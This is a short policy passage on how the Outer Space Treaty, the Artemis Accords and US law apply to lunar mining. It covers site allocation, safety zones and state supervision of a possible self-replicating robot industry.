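Existing law settles only part of the question. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every country explore and use space but forbids them to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as national territory. It does not mention mining. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, say that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. China and Russia were not among the founding signatories. A 2015 American law lets American companies own what they extract.

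A company may be able to own the lunar ice it digs up, but no agreement specifies how much it may take or who has priority when two companies want the same crater. The accords call for countries to announce their operations and allow temporary "safety zones" around them to prevent interference. If the zones grew or became permanent, they could work much like territorial claims.

How sites are allocated matters early, because the best ones are scarce even though the Solar System has plenty of rock. For example, an industry near the Moon's sunny poles could soon outgrow one elsewhere. A first-come, first-served rule would push countries to hurry. Auctions, or limits on how much polar land one owner may occupy, would reduce the advantage of arriving first.

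The treaty also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. A government could use that power to refuse a licence to any lunar factory that did not depend on parts from Earth. The treaty would not bind machines outside human control, and even countries can withdraw by giving one year's notice, which is long enough for a fast-growing robot industry to double in size.
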